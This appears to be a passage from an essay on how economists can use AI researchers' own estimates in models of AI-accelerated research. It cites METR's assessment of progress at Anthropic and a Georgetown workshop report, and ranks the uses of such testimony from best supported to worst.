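METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised another well-informed group. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. METR then estimated that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Almost everyone had overestimated how much AI would help programmers in 2025, but a year later some of the people most aware of that mistake seem to have underestimated how much it was helping an AI laboratory. Discounting optimistic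 claims by a fixed amount would have reduced the first error but increased the second.

The economists who build these models are also a self-selected group. Cunningham works at METR, which supported the paper he wrote with eight colleagues, and all nine are affiliated with the same new institute. Economists who think the subject is silly generally don't write papers about it, so a survey of the literature misses them, just as a survey of AI companies misses people who never wanted to work there.

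Economists outside the AI laboratories have little data, so some of their models rely on practitioners' guesses. These models are not fully independent of researchers' views, and any agreement between the two is partly circular.

Economists do have one advantage in that they write down their assumptions. Readers can change the value of σ in Whitfill and Wu's model and see how the results change. They can't test a researcher's statement that an intelligence explosion is likely in the same way unless an interviewer has drawn out the reasoning behind it.

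### Would better data settle it?

Better data would help less than one might hope, according to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*. Their report describes a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much sooner. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

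- AI does a growing share of research, and each improvement produces a larger one, until progress explodes.
- AI does a growing share of research, but each improvement produces a smaller one, and progress fizzles out.
- AI speeds up some tasks enormously, but the tasks it cannot do hold back the rest.
- AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

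The economic models cover the first three pictures well. The first two, explosion and fizzle, differ only in whether r is above one, and the third is the weak-links argument. The fourth is harder to represent because the task models assume a fixed list of tasks. If the list keeps growing, people could remain essential even after AI has learned every task on the original list.

Toner and colleagues explain how sceptics and optimists about rapid AI progress can each reconcile their views with evidence that seems to count against them. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, while optimists blame poor software tools that developers will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, optimists expect the remaining tasks to follow sooner. Sceptics reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so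 rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Both interpretations are reasonable and fit the same data.

METR's work at Anthropic partly supports this finding. Even with access to confidential data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it. But Mowshowitz reports that the assessment led many people to expect fast progress sooner. New data can evidently change people's minds about how fast AI is progressing, even if it doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

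Evidence is more useful when people say in advance what would change their minds. Field and colleagues asked for such milestones, and participants discussed them in 22 of the 25 interviews. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees reported a twelvefold gain, which would already meet that milestone, but the measured pace of progress has only doubled. Self-reports would therefore have settled very little, but a milestone based on the measured pace could have divided the two groups.

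### What testimony is good for

The objections do not apply equally to every use of researchers' views. From best supported to worst, economists can use them

1. **as a reason to build the models.** Many people with influence over AI development take the feedback loop seriously, and even a biased belief can guide a company's budget.
2. **to describe how the work is done.** Researchers can report which tasks AI has taken over, how long jobs wait for chips and what goes wrong. Companies can check these answers against their records, and a few good witnesses are enough to show that a bottleneck exists.
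3. **to track change.** Cunningham and colleagues find the size of reported gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. The danger is that the amount of exaggeration changes too, for example when a study about it becomes famous.
4. **to estimate the effect of modest changes**, such as doubling a team. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity instead of individual engineers about gains from AI, and the same advice seems sensible here. The answers are too imprecise to determine σ, but they can rule out extreme values of other parameters.
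5. **to measure the present uplift from AI.** An economist has to correct for exaggeration, then for the choice of tasks, and then for the limits that computing power places on research. Each correction is uncertain, and together they can turn a fourfold gain into one of 30 percent or less.
6. **to predict what happens after full automation.** Nobody has experience of such a laboratory, small changes in wording can move the answers a long way, and the respondents' reasoning usually stays hidden. A researcher's probability of an intelligence explosion is therefore a poor model input, although the argument behind it may be worth modelling.
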